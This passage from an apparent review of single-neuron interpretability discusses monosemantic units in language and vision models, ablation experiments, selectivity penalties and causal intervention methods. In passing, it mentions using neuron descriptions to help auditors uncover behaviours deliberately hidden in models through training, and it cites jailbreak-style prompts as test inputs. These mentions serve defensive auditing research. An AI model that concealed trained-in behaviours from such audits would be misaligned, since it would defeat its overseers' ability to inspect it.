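In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Each MLP block in such a model contains many groups of units, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, which increased the loss by 2.9 per cent. This means that few units matter much for any one prediction.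 It doesn't mean that the model could do without 92 per cent of its units, because the silenced units changed from token to token.

To count a unit's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove each strong activation and which later parts used it. They grouped the activations that worked in similar ways. Most units had only one group, or had one group whose effect far outweighed the rest. One unit responded to Colorado but had a rare second job related to tornadoes. This way of counting is less arbitrary than asking whether two texts seem related, because it depends on how the model uses the unit and not only on what a person notices. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic.

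They also had AI agents run experiments on units and write a short description of each. Given only a unit's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations that the judge predicted from the description undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the unit off, although this test covered only strong activations. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

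The 95 per cent figure is less impressive for rare triggers, for the same reason that the school bus unit had so many false alarms. Suppose a unit responds to one passage in 1,000 of ordinary text, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the passage activates the unit. Only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge selected would then activate the unit. The repair test is more convincing because it checks whether the description captures the activations that affect the model's predictions.

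### Two Johns

One unit in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, traditionally the apostle John. In both cases the unit raises the score for "John". An automatic description of the unit, based on what triggers it, didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to explain why they focus on what units write.

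The unit looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers, but it has one job when judged by what it writes. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to look for units that add two unrelated concepts to the running list at once, and found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the list a unit writes keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

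Counting jobs by what units write makes a low number more likely, since a unit with a hundred unrelated triggers still writes only one list. A model can reasonably use the same unit to produce the word "John" for a hacker's tool and an apostle. That unit would be a poor candidate for a grandmother cell, because a cell for the apostle should respond to him whatever the next word is, and should not respond to the tool.

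### Steering and detection with single units

If a unit writes one thing, researchers should be able to make a model produce more of it by adding that unit's list themselves. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, reports a test of this on all 442,368 MLP units in Qwen3-8B. Its makers pushed each unit alone, once up and once down, and asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. When they pushed one unit in layer 7, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus."

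These pushes were very large. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole running list and became smaller only if the reply was incoherent. The experiment therefore tests what a unit's list can do when pushed this hard, not what the unit does in normal use. Pushing with random lists of the same length would help show how much the choice of unit matters. The experiment used only one question, and an AI model sorted the replies without anyone checking its labels. Repeating 580 of the clear cases under slightly different computing conditions gave the same result in 536.

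Shone and Dunlap then tested more practical uses. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose units by the texts that activated them most strongly, their automatically generated descriptions and what they write, without further training. The chosen units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models through extra training.

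The difference between steering and detection makes sense if the information about harm is spread across many units. A trained classifier can combine weak evidence from all of them, while steering needs only one list that pushes the output in the right direction.

### How much depends on the threshold?

The survey from 2025 counts a unit as active whenever its activation is positive, while Tigges and colleagues look mainly at about the top and bottom 3 per cent of each unit's activations. A unit that looks mixed by the first standard can easily have one job by the second.

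Cammarata acknowledges that the share of units with one job depends on whether weak activations are counted. One unit activates most strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata argues that including weak activations mostly adds related things, and that some responses seem unrelated only because a tool checks the wrong part of the text. The *Titanic* unit, for example, often activates because the next word is "boat", which a tool that checks only the preceding text will miss. About 97 per cent of the strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

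A threshold that sounds strict can still include many unrelated tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a passage about the *Titanic*. The top 3 per cent of a unit's activations would cover 300 of those 10,000 tokens, so at least 299 would come from other passages. If the researcher instead counted only activations of at least half the maximum, nearly all might come from passages about the ship. Both thresholds are reasonable, but they could lead to different labels for the same unit.

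The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability research is supposed to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, so its explanations should also work on unusual inputs. It suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. This is a good criticism of broad claims about units, because tests on ordinary text would miss a second job that appears only in unusual text. Finding such a job wouldn't change the results for ordinary text.

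### Larger models use more units per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many units must stay on for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

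| Family | Weights | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3** | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| **Qwen3** | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| **OLMo** | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| **Granite** | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase in the number of units may come from how the study set its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9 per cent allows them a smaller increase in loss. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed an increase of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. The number of units might rise less if the limit were a fixed amount.

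These results are consistent with each unit having one job, because 286,000 units could each be doing a different one. But they make the claim less useful, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. A narrow question, such as which verb to use, may involve only a few hundred of the units.

inneratom-ai also questions the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Their test left one expert untouched, a shared one that is on for every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active units instead of 7.8. If the units all compete in one ranking, the model needs 12 per cent to stay within the same limit.

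The router may also make units look more selective than they are. A unit in an expert for computer code receives mostly code, so its strongest activations will come from a narrow range of tokens whatever it responds to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the units looked almost as selective. This test did not include the model in Tigges and colleagues' study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The test also measured selectivity, so it does not directly affect their result about silencing weak activations.

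### A search for grandmother cells in hospital data

Few studies of artificial networks explicitly look for grandmother cells. Knauer and Rodner did so in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026). They gave it records from emergency departments and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts they studied were diagnostic codes, including those for transport accidents.

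For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much a unit's activation reveals about whether a patient has that diagnosis. They turned the rank into a score called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the share of units that do at least as well. The best unit for a concept has a surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74, and the worst has a surprisal of 0. A unit's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of the unit's total surprisal:

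$$\text{selectivity}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{i,j}}{\text{surprisal}_{i,1} + \text{surprisal}_{i,2} + \dots}$$

A perfect grandmother cell would score 1. It would be among the best units for one concept and the worst for all the others.

Most units were not selective for any diagnosis. The highest selectivity score was 0.73, for a congenital malformations unit in the intensive care task. Its surprisal was 6.13, which ranked fifth among the 2,304 units for that concept. In each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the unit with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity, and the result was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. They concluded that some units were moderately selective but none were grandmother cells.

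Even the unit with the highest score may not be "moderately selective". When a patient had a congenital malformation, the unit's activation depended most on earlier stays in intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. None of these is specific to malformations, so the unit may respond to a general pattern of illness that is more common among such patients. Selectivity also depends on ranks, so a unit can rank fifth of 2,304 even if its activation is a poor guide to the diagnosis, as long as most other units are worse.

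### Many units for one fact

A language model could consist entirely of units that each have one job and still have no grandmother cells. In a simple version of the question about Dallas, one unit responds to Texas and adds 2 points to the scores of "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston". Another responds to requests for a capital and adds 2 points to "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Albany". Together they give "Austin" 4 points and every other city at most 2, so the model answers correctly. But neither unit represents the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

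This arrangement also saves units. With one unit for each of the 50 states and one for capitals, a model can use 51 units to answer 50 questions. Adding one unit for largest cities lets it answer another 50. Linsefors asks how a model could store more facts than it has units without superposition. Combining single-purpose units in this way is one possible answer.

Removing one unit from this toy model would affect many facts. Without the unit for capitals, Austin would tie with Dallas and Houston, and the cities within every other state would tie too. Without the Texas unit, Austin would tie with Sacramento and Albany, and the model would also do worse on questions about other Texan cities. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group in the real model, it similarly answered with other states' capitals.

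In the real circuit, the group for Dallas contained two units, one mainly for Houston and the other for various places in Texas. One of the units for saying "Austin" responded to words ending in "un". None of these is a Dallas unit or an Austin unit in the way that Lettvin's cells were mother cells, and they are closer to Barlow's cardinal cells. Of the two localist claims, the claim that units are single-purpose may hold, but the claim of coverage fails for facts.

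Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by switching units off. They usually had to switch off many units before a model got a fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to that fact. A model could still contain a unit that responds more strongly to one fact than to anything else, which would satisfy Page's definition, but the model would rarely depend on that unit alone.

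## What happens to a model's decisions when selective units are removed?

Suppose a network answers "zebra" when a score exceeds 1. Unit A is active only for zebras, but its weight to the score is zero. Unit B responds to stripes and unit C to upright manes, and both have a weight of 1. A photograph of a zebra gives A an activation of 5 and the other two an activation of 2 each, so the score is

$$z = 0 \times 5 + 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 4$$

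| Units removed | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | Zebra |
| **A** | 4 | Zebra |
| **B** | 2 | Zebra |
| **C** | 2 | Zebra |
| **B and C** | 0 | Not a zebra |

Any test of responses would identify unit A as a zebra detector, but the network does not use it. Unit B is a worse zebra detector because it also responds to tigers and deckchairs, but B and C together determine the network's answer. Someone who removed one unit at a time and checked only the answers would conclude that none of the three matters. The score is more informative because it falls by 2 when B is removed and does not change when A is removed.

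Real networks have backups of this kind. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes and colleagues found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none, and that several units could store the same feature. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger found that removing two units together from a small network that read handwritten digits often did more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

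A different test removes the concept from the picture rather than the unit from the network. *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for labelling units in vision models, used an image generator to erase volcanoes from photographs. The activation of a ResNet-50 unit labelled "volcano" then fell almost to zero, and a unit for steam trains behaved the same way. This is better evidence about what a unit responds to than a set of top images, because the rest of the picture stays much the same, but unit A would pass this test too.

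### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units matter most to a network's performance. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit by how selectively, on average, it responded to the class that activated it most. They then fixed the unit at zero for every image and measured how much the network's performance on new images fell.

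In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a highly selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either.

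Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a selective unit. If a unit is active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fixing it at zero changes nothing for images of the other 999. Even if the network misclassified every image of that class, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing an unselective unit can affect every image. This difference can't fully explain the result for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

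The same study suggests that networks that rely heavily on single units do worse on new images. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could only memorise them, and then removed units in random order. Networks that had memorised labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct ones. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

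Memorising networks can mask this weakness by storing copies of the same information. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout, even those trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the dropout share, after which accuracy fell quickly. They had predicted this, because dropout favours making only as many copies as a network needs to withstand it.

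### Large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit experiment but also measured the loss for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Without it, accuracy over all scenes fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Since overall accuracy is the average over all classes, these two account for about half of the overall loss:

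$$\frac{23 + 15}{365} \approx 0.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Removing any single unit in this network lowered overall performance by less than 1 point. But for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered performance on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls, after the removal of a unit that responds to waterfalls.

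Freiesleben finds these effects unconvincing and puts the average loss for a class at about 8 per cent, with 50 per cent as an extreme case. The 8 per cent presumably refers to the class that each unit affects most. It cannot be an average over all classes, because that would equal the overall loss.

Almost any change to a network makes it misclassify some images, so the largest of 365 class losses will look impressive partly by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the new axes one at a time. The worst class losses were smaller than when single units were removed, so chance alone does not explain the damage.

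A unit's responses also helped to predict which class its removal would damage most. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to make this prediction from the overlap between each unit's activations and a list of labelled concepts. For units in networks it had not been fitted to, the classifier was right 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. The concepts a unit responds to are therefore a partial guide to how the network uses it.

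Two members of Morcos's team accepted the point about single classes but thought the link was weak. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) reported a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the most damage its removal did to any one class. Selectivity would then account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that damage. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

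Amjad and colleagues offered another way to reconcile the results, based on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two late units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the most selective units seem to matter least across the whole network, because late units are both more selective and less important.

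They found this pattern in small, fully connected networks by removing many units in order of selectivity, so that backup units could not mask the damage. The pattern does not explain Morcos and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10, where selective units were less important even within the early layers.

### Removing twenty units at once

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16, the scene classifier in which they had found the airplane unit. For each of the 365 scenes, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that scene in the training images. They then removed the units at the top of the list and tested the network on new images, without any retraining. The results for ski resorts were:

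| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the right scene out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| **All 512** | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| **All but the top 4** | 64.0% | – |
| **All but the top 20** | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| **Only the top 20** | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in the first test and 0.27 per cent in the second. Other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy for that scene in the first test to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

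Overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, but ski resorts alone can't account for that drop. One class in 365 can contribute at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too. This makes sense, because the top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. None of them is a ski resort unit, and the network recognises a ski resort from a combination of features that also occur in other scenes.

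Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a nameable concept were important to many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. Class selectivity can therefore be a poor guide to which units are interpretable or important. A snow unit, for example, responds to one recognisable thing and the network uses it, but it doesn't strongly favour any single scene.

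Because removing single units had small effects, Freiesleben inferred that removing all 37 airplane units in ResNet would probably do little to its recognition of airplanes. Experiments that removed groups of units make this less likely. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. However, both teams that removed groups chose the units by how much damage their removal did. A network could give the same results even if the units that people would label "airplane" had no effect on its decisions.

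In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), researchers selected units by their responses. Their model, Topo-Omni, arranges units on a sheet, where face-responsive units cluster together. The researchers suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images, then tested the model on four categories of picture. This specifically impaired its performance on faces. When they instead shifted the activity of 15 per cent of the face-selective units towards "face", the model identified a face in nearly every picture.

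This closely resembles the effect Konorski expected from damage to a "gnostic field" in the brain. It supports the idea that the model relies on face-selective units to recognise faces. But the finding is about a group of units and a whole category, so it doesn't show that any one unit is indispensable or that one familiar face has its own unit.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar effect in an audio model. Switching off the units most specific to certain classes, such as genres of music, affected classification more than switching off the same number of random units. But the model got better at recognising country and pop, perhaps because it had relied too heavily on the removed units and mistaken other music for the genres those units were specific to. A loss for one class and a gain for another can cancel out in overall accuracy.

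Removing units can also change what appears in a generated picture. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that generates pictures of churches, and more than half of the tree area disappeared. The network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to walls, but not to trees or the sky. The door units therefore strongly influence the picture, but other units also affect whether a door appears.

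### The sentiment unit

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a language model on about 86 million Amazon reviews and found a unit whose activation was a good guide to whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much depended on it. They trained simple classifiers to judge reviews from the language model's activations, using either all the units, all except the sentiment unit, or the sentiment unit alone:

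| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| **All but the sentiment unit** | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| **Only the sentiment unit** | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The sentiment unit was almost enough by itself to classify sentiment, but leaving it out made hardly any difference. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better on the Stanford data than the sentiment unit alone, so information about sentiment was clearly available in many units.

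This is weaker evidence about what a working model uses. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to rely on the remaining units. In the zebra example, this would be like removing B and then doubling the weight of C. A classifier already trained to weight the sentiment unit heavily might have done much worse without it. The unit also remained active inside the language model while the model read each review, like the tree cells in the monkey's brain.

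Retraining can restore most of a model's accuracy even after severe damage. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80 per cent of the channels in the most important layers of an image classifier, and further training brought its accuracy back to within four percentage points of the original.

A later paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, reports that in a range of language models, a single direction mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. If many units contribute to that direction, that would help explain why a classifier could do without one of them.

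### Training networks to avoid selective units

Removing a unit from a finished network shows what happens to a network that learned with that unit in place. It cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units at all. For this reason, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

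$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the usual classification error, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. In the second part, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. If $\alpha$ is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, while the first part adds 0.69 when the network gives the correct class a probability of one half.

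They trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 20 random starts for each setting. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. Penalising selectivity at $\alpha$ = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. At $\alpha$ = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without a penalty, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and to about 25 per cent at $\alpha$ = +5. In a network for CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

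A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of them, like the rotated codes discussed earlier. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these directions also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply rotated its code there. In the last two, their selectivity changed very little, which suggests that near the output a network can keep its class information in directions when the penalty discourages selective units.

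The study shows that a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The penalty also targets only selectivity for classes, so the result is weaker evidence about units for things such as snow, which occur in many classes.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that the timing of the penalty matters. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

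They then applied a strong penalty ($\alpha$ = −20) to the early and middle layers. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was significantly lower throughout. When it began after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. At an $\alpha$ of −1, the penalty made little difference in either case, so the 2-point gain that Leavitt and Morcos saw in a smaller network did not reappear.

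Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units are crude shortcuts that help the network start learning. At first, the early and late layers compute similar things, so late layers can use simple class detectors from early ones. Later the network develops better methods, but some of the old detectors remain. This part of the account is speculative, but it would explain how a unit like A in the zebra example could arise. It also fits their removal experiments. In the early and middle layers of the trained network, removing the most selective units first did less harm than removing units at random, while in the last group of layers it did more.

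### Choosing a value and a comparison

Researchers remove a unit by fixing its activation at some value, usually zero or its average, and part of any measured damage may come from that choice rather than from losing the concept. If a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 12, later layers never received a zero from it in training, but they did receive values near its average of 10. If a unit is instead at zero for half of all images and at 10 for the rest, its average of 5 is the value they never received. Morcos and colleagues found that zero did significantly less damage than the average in their CIFAR-10 networks, while Amjad and colleagues found a few cases where the average did slightly less.

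Setting one unit to a value it normally takes can still produce an unusual combination with the values of the other units. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often push a network into states it does not reach on its own. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

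For example, one unit might respond to daylight and another to artificial light, with activations $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 3 for every photograph. A later unit that computes $\max(0,\, 3 - a - b)$ would then never be active. But if a researcher sets the daylight unit to zero for an outdoor photograph where $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 0, the later unit's activation becomes 3. This may change the network's answer, even though the later unit normally has no effect on it. Grant and colleagues adapted a training method that keeps altered activations closer to normal ones, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

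Researchers need to choose the comparison as carefully as the value. If there are only two possible answers, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely, so almost any group of units can look specific to one of them. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) examined how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment from speech. It compared each group of selected units with 20 random groups that matched its number of units in each layer. For the eight groups with the largest effects on one set of recordings, the researchers also drew comparison groups with similar levels of activity.

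Matching the compared units for activity matters because switching off a unit that is usually inactive changes less than switching off one that is often active. This difference may have affected the studies that compared class-selective units with random ones in image networks. A unit that responds to one class in a thousand is inactive most of the time, so removing the random units may have done more damage simply because they were more active.

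Leavitt and Morcos's position paper proposes an alternative to comparing selective units with random ones. It suggests comparing the removal of a unit that responds to curves with the removal of a direction that represents curves across many units. If removing the direction does more damage to the recognition of round objects, the network relies more on the distributed code than on the single unit. Zhou and colleagues compared units only with random directions, which are a much weaker baseline.

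Another way to measure the effect of removing units is to compare two decisions about the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. The study used 1,000 boards on which two squares each had only one possible digit, and identified units in the last layer that were linked to particular squares. Fixing the unit or units for one square at their average lowered the score of that square's correct digit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The score for the other square rose by 0.66.

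General damage to the model should have affected both squares, so this is strong evidence that the units were needed for one particular decision. Yet the middle layers had ranked the correct digit first before these units became involved. The units resemble Thomas and French's bottleneck cells, because the model can't act on the answer without them even though other units have already computed it.

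## Can a single-unit finding show which features a model uses to decide?

Suppose a doctor suspects that a mole classifier relies on rulers in the photographs. The doctor wants to know whether a ruler changes the diagnosis, and a unit that responds to rulers is useful only as evidence about that. Switching the unit off might change many diagnoses, but this wouldn't show that rulers were responsible, because the unit might also respond to the straight edge of a sticking plaster or to the lighting that clinics use when they measure a mole.

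Freiesleben proposes two criteria for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the model receives an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. The letter *m* in Newton's law of gravitation meets both, because it stands for an object's mass and a larger value leads to a stronger predicted pull. The criteria correspond to Akakhievitch's response test and removal test. Freiesleben concludes that single units mostly fail them, since the units overlap only weakly with human concepts and networks perform nearly as well without them.

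Olah and colleagues had argued for the opposite view in 2020. They studied many units in InceptionV1, mainly through activation maximisation, and interpreted the weights between units as steps of reasoning. One car unit, for example, combines the responses of earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights are better evidence than images of what activates each unit, because they are part of the computation. But this interpretation still depends on labelling the earlier units correctly, and the car unit is in a hidden layer, so its response is not the model's final classification.

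Suppose a researcher finds a wheel unit in such a network and concludes that the network uses wheels to recognise cars. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The unit responds to wheels in the images that the researcher tested.
2. It responds to wheels themselves, not to something that usually accompanies them.
3. Its activity changes the score for "car".
4. It changes the score because it carries information about wheels.
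5. All of this also holds for images outside the test.

### Wheels, or what comes with wheels?

A unit can seem to respond to a concept by chance. A researcher who compares 256 units with 1,197 concepts makes about 306,000 comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false match, about 15,000 pairs will look related even if none are. An easy remedy is to choose the unit with one set of images and measure it on another, counting misses and false alarms as well as the strongest responses.

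Testing on new images doesn't show which features a model uses if those images contain the same coincidences as the old ones. Freiesleben lists four kinds of feature that could separate sweaters from shoes: the shape that defines them, clues that people also use (such as shoelaces), clues that people don't use (such as a fine texture typical of sweaters), and accidents of the data, such as the background. He cites evidence that image networks rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on overall shape. A unit that seems to detect sweaters may therefore be responding to knitted wool, in which case it should respond just as strongly to a knitted scarf.

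Backgrounds can mislead in the same way. In a well-known case that Freiesleben mentions, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose 95 of 100 wolf photographs show snow and 5 of 100 husky photographs do. A snow unit would then be active for 100 photographs, 95 of them of wolves, and removing it would ruin the network's ability to recognise wolves. On these photographs the unit would meet both of Freiesleben's criteria for "wolf", although it responds only to snow. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, mentions that wildlife photographs also tend to have blurred backgrounds, a less obvious coincidence.

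Researchers can separate a feature from its companions with pictures in which the two don't occur together:

| Picture | Wheel unit | Road unit | Circle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car on a road** | Active | Active | Active |
| **Same car with the wheels erased** | Silent | Active | Silent |
| **Wheel leaning on a garden wall** | Active | Silent | Active |
| **Dinner plate on a table** | Silent | Silent | Active |

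The first row alone can't distinguish the three units, yet photographs like it make up most of what a car classifier learns from.

No set of pictures can rule out every alternative account of what a unit responds to. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, suggests that where people see an airplane, a unit may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that the things people apply a word to never fully determine what it refers to. Methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts can also mislabel a unit because the right concept may not be on the list.

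A researcher who wants to predict a network's answers needs to rule out only the descriptions that would predict different answers for some picture the network could receive. "Airplane" and "shiny tube with horizontal bars" predict different answers for a matt black bomber and a chrome exhaust pipe, so showing the network pictures of both objects would help to decide between the descriptions. Räz also recommends artificial images in which researchers control and label the parts and textures as well as the final classes.

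*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability, calls what a network represents the content and the part that carries it the vehicle. Knowing exactly which unit is involved doesn't answer a question about content, such as the essay's example of whether a model represents dogs or just "fluffy looking things". The essay quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote that their unit for cats and cars responded to parts of each and "not some subtle shared feature". If the later account is right that this unit detects V-shaped outlines, they were wrong about the content even though they had identified the vehicle correctly.

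### How much of the effect passes through one unit?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that an internal part helps to explain what a model does only once researchers have shown that it affects the output. Researchers usually test this by removing the unit, but other units can compensate and hide its influence, and the removal can cause unusual activations that exaggerate it. A more informative experiment changes the picture before changing the unit.

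Suppose a photograph of a car gets a score of 0.90 for "car". A researcher erases the wheels with an image editor, and the score falls to 0.50. The researcher then runs the edited photograph through the network again, this time setting the wheel unit to the activation it had for the original photograph. The score rises to 0.55. The unit's share of the effect is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = \frac{1}{8}$$

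The drop of 0.40 is the evidence that the network uses wheels, and it does not depend on finding any unit. This evidence still needs a control, because the editing may have left a smudge or removed the shadow under the car. Erasing an equally large patch of the door would show how much of the drop comes from editing alone.

The eighth of the effect that returned is evidence about this unit. The other seven eighths did not return, perhaps because they pass through other units. It would be wrong to conclude from the small share that wheels hardly matter, or to expect the network to ignore wheels once this unit is off.

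The unit's share also depends on the scale. If the scores are probabilities, the researcher could convert them to log-odds by dividing the probability of "car" by the probability of everything else and taking the logarithm. The three scores become 2.20, 0 and 0.20, and the share falls from an eighth to about an eleventh.

The shares of different units also don't have to add up to one. Suppose two units, A and B, both respond to wheels. If the network needs both to recognise a car, restoring either one alone does nothing, so each gets a share of zero. If either is enough, restoring either one brings back the whole effect, so each gets a share of one and the shares add up to two.

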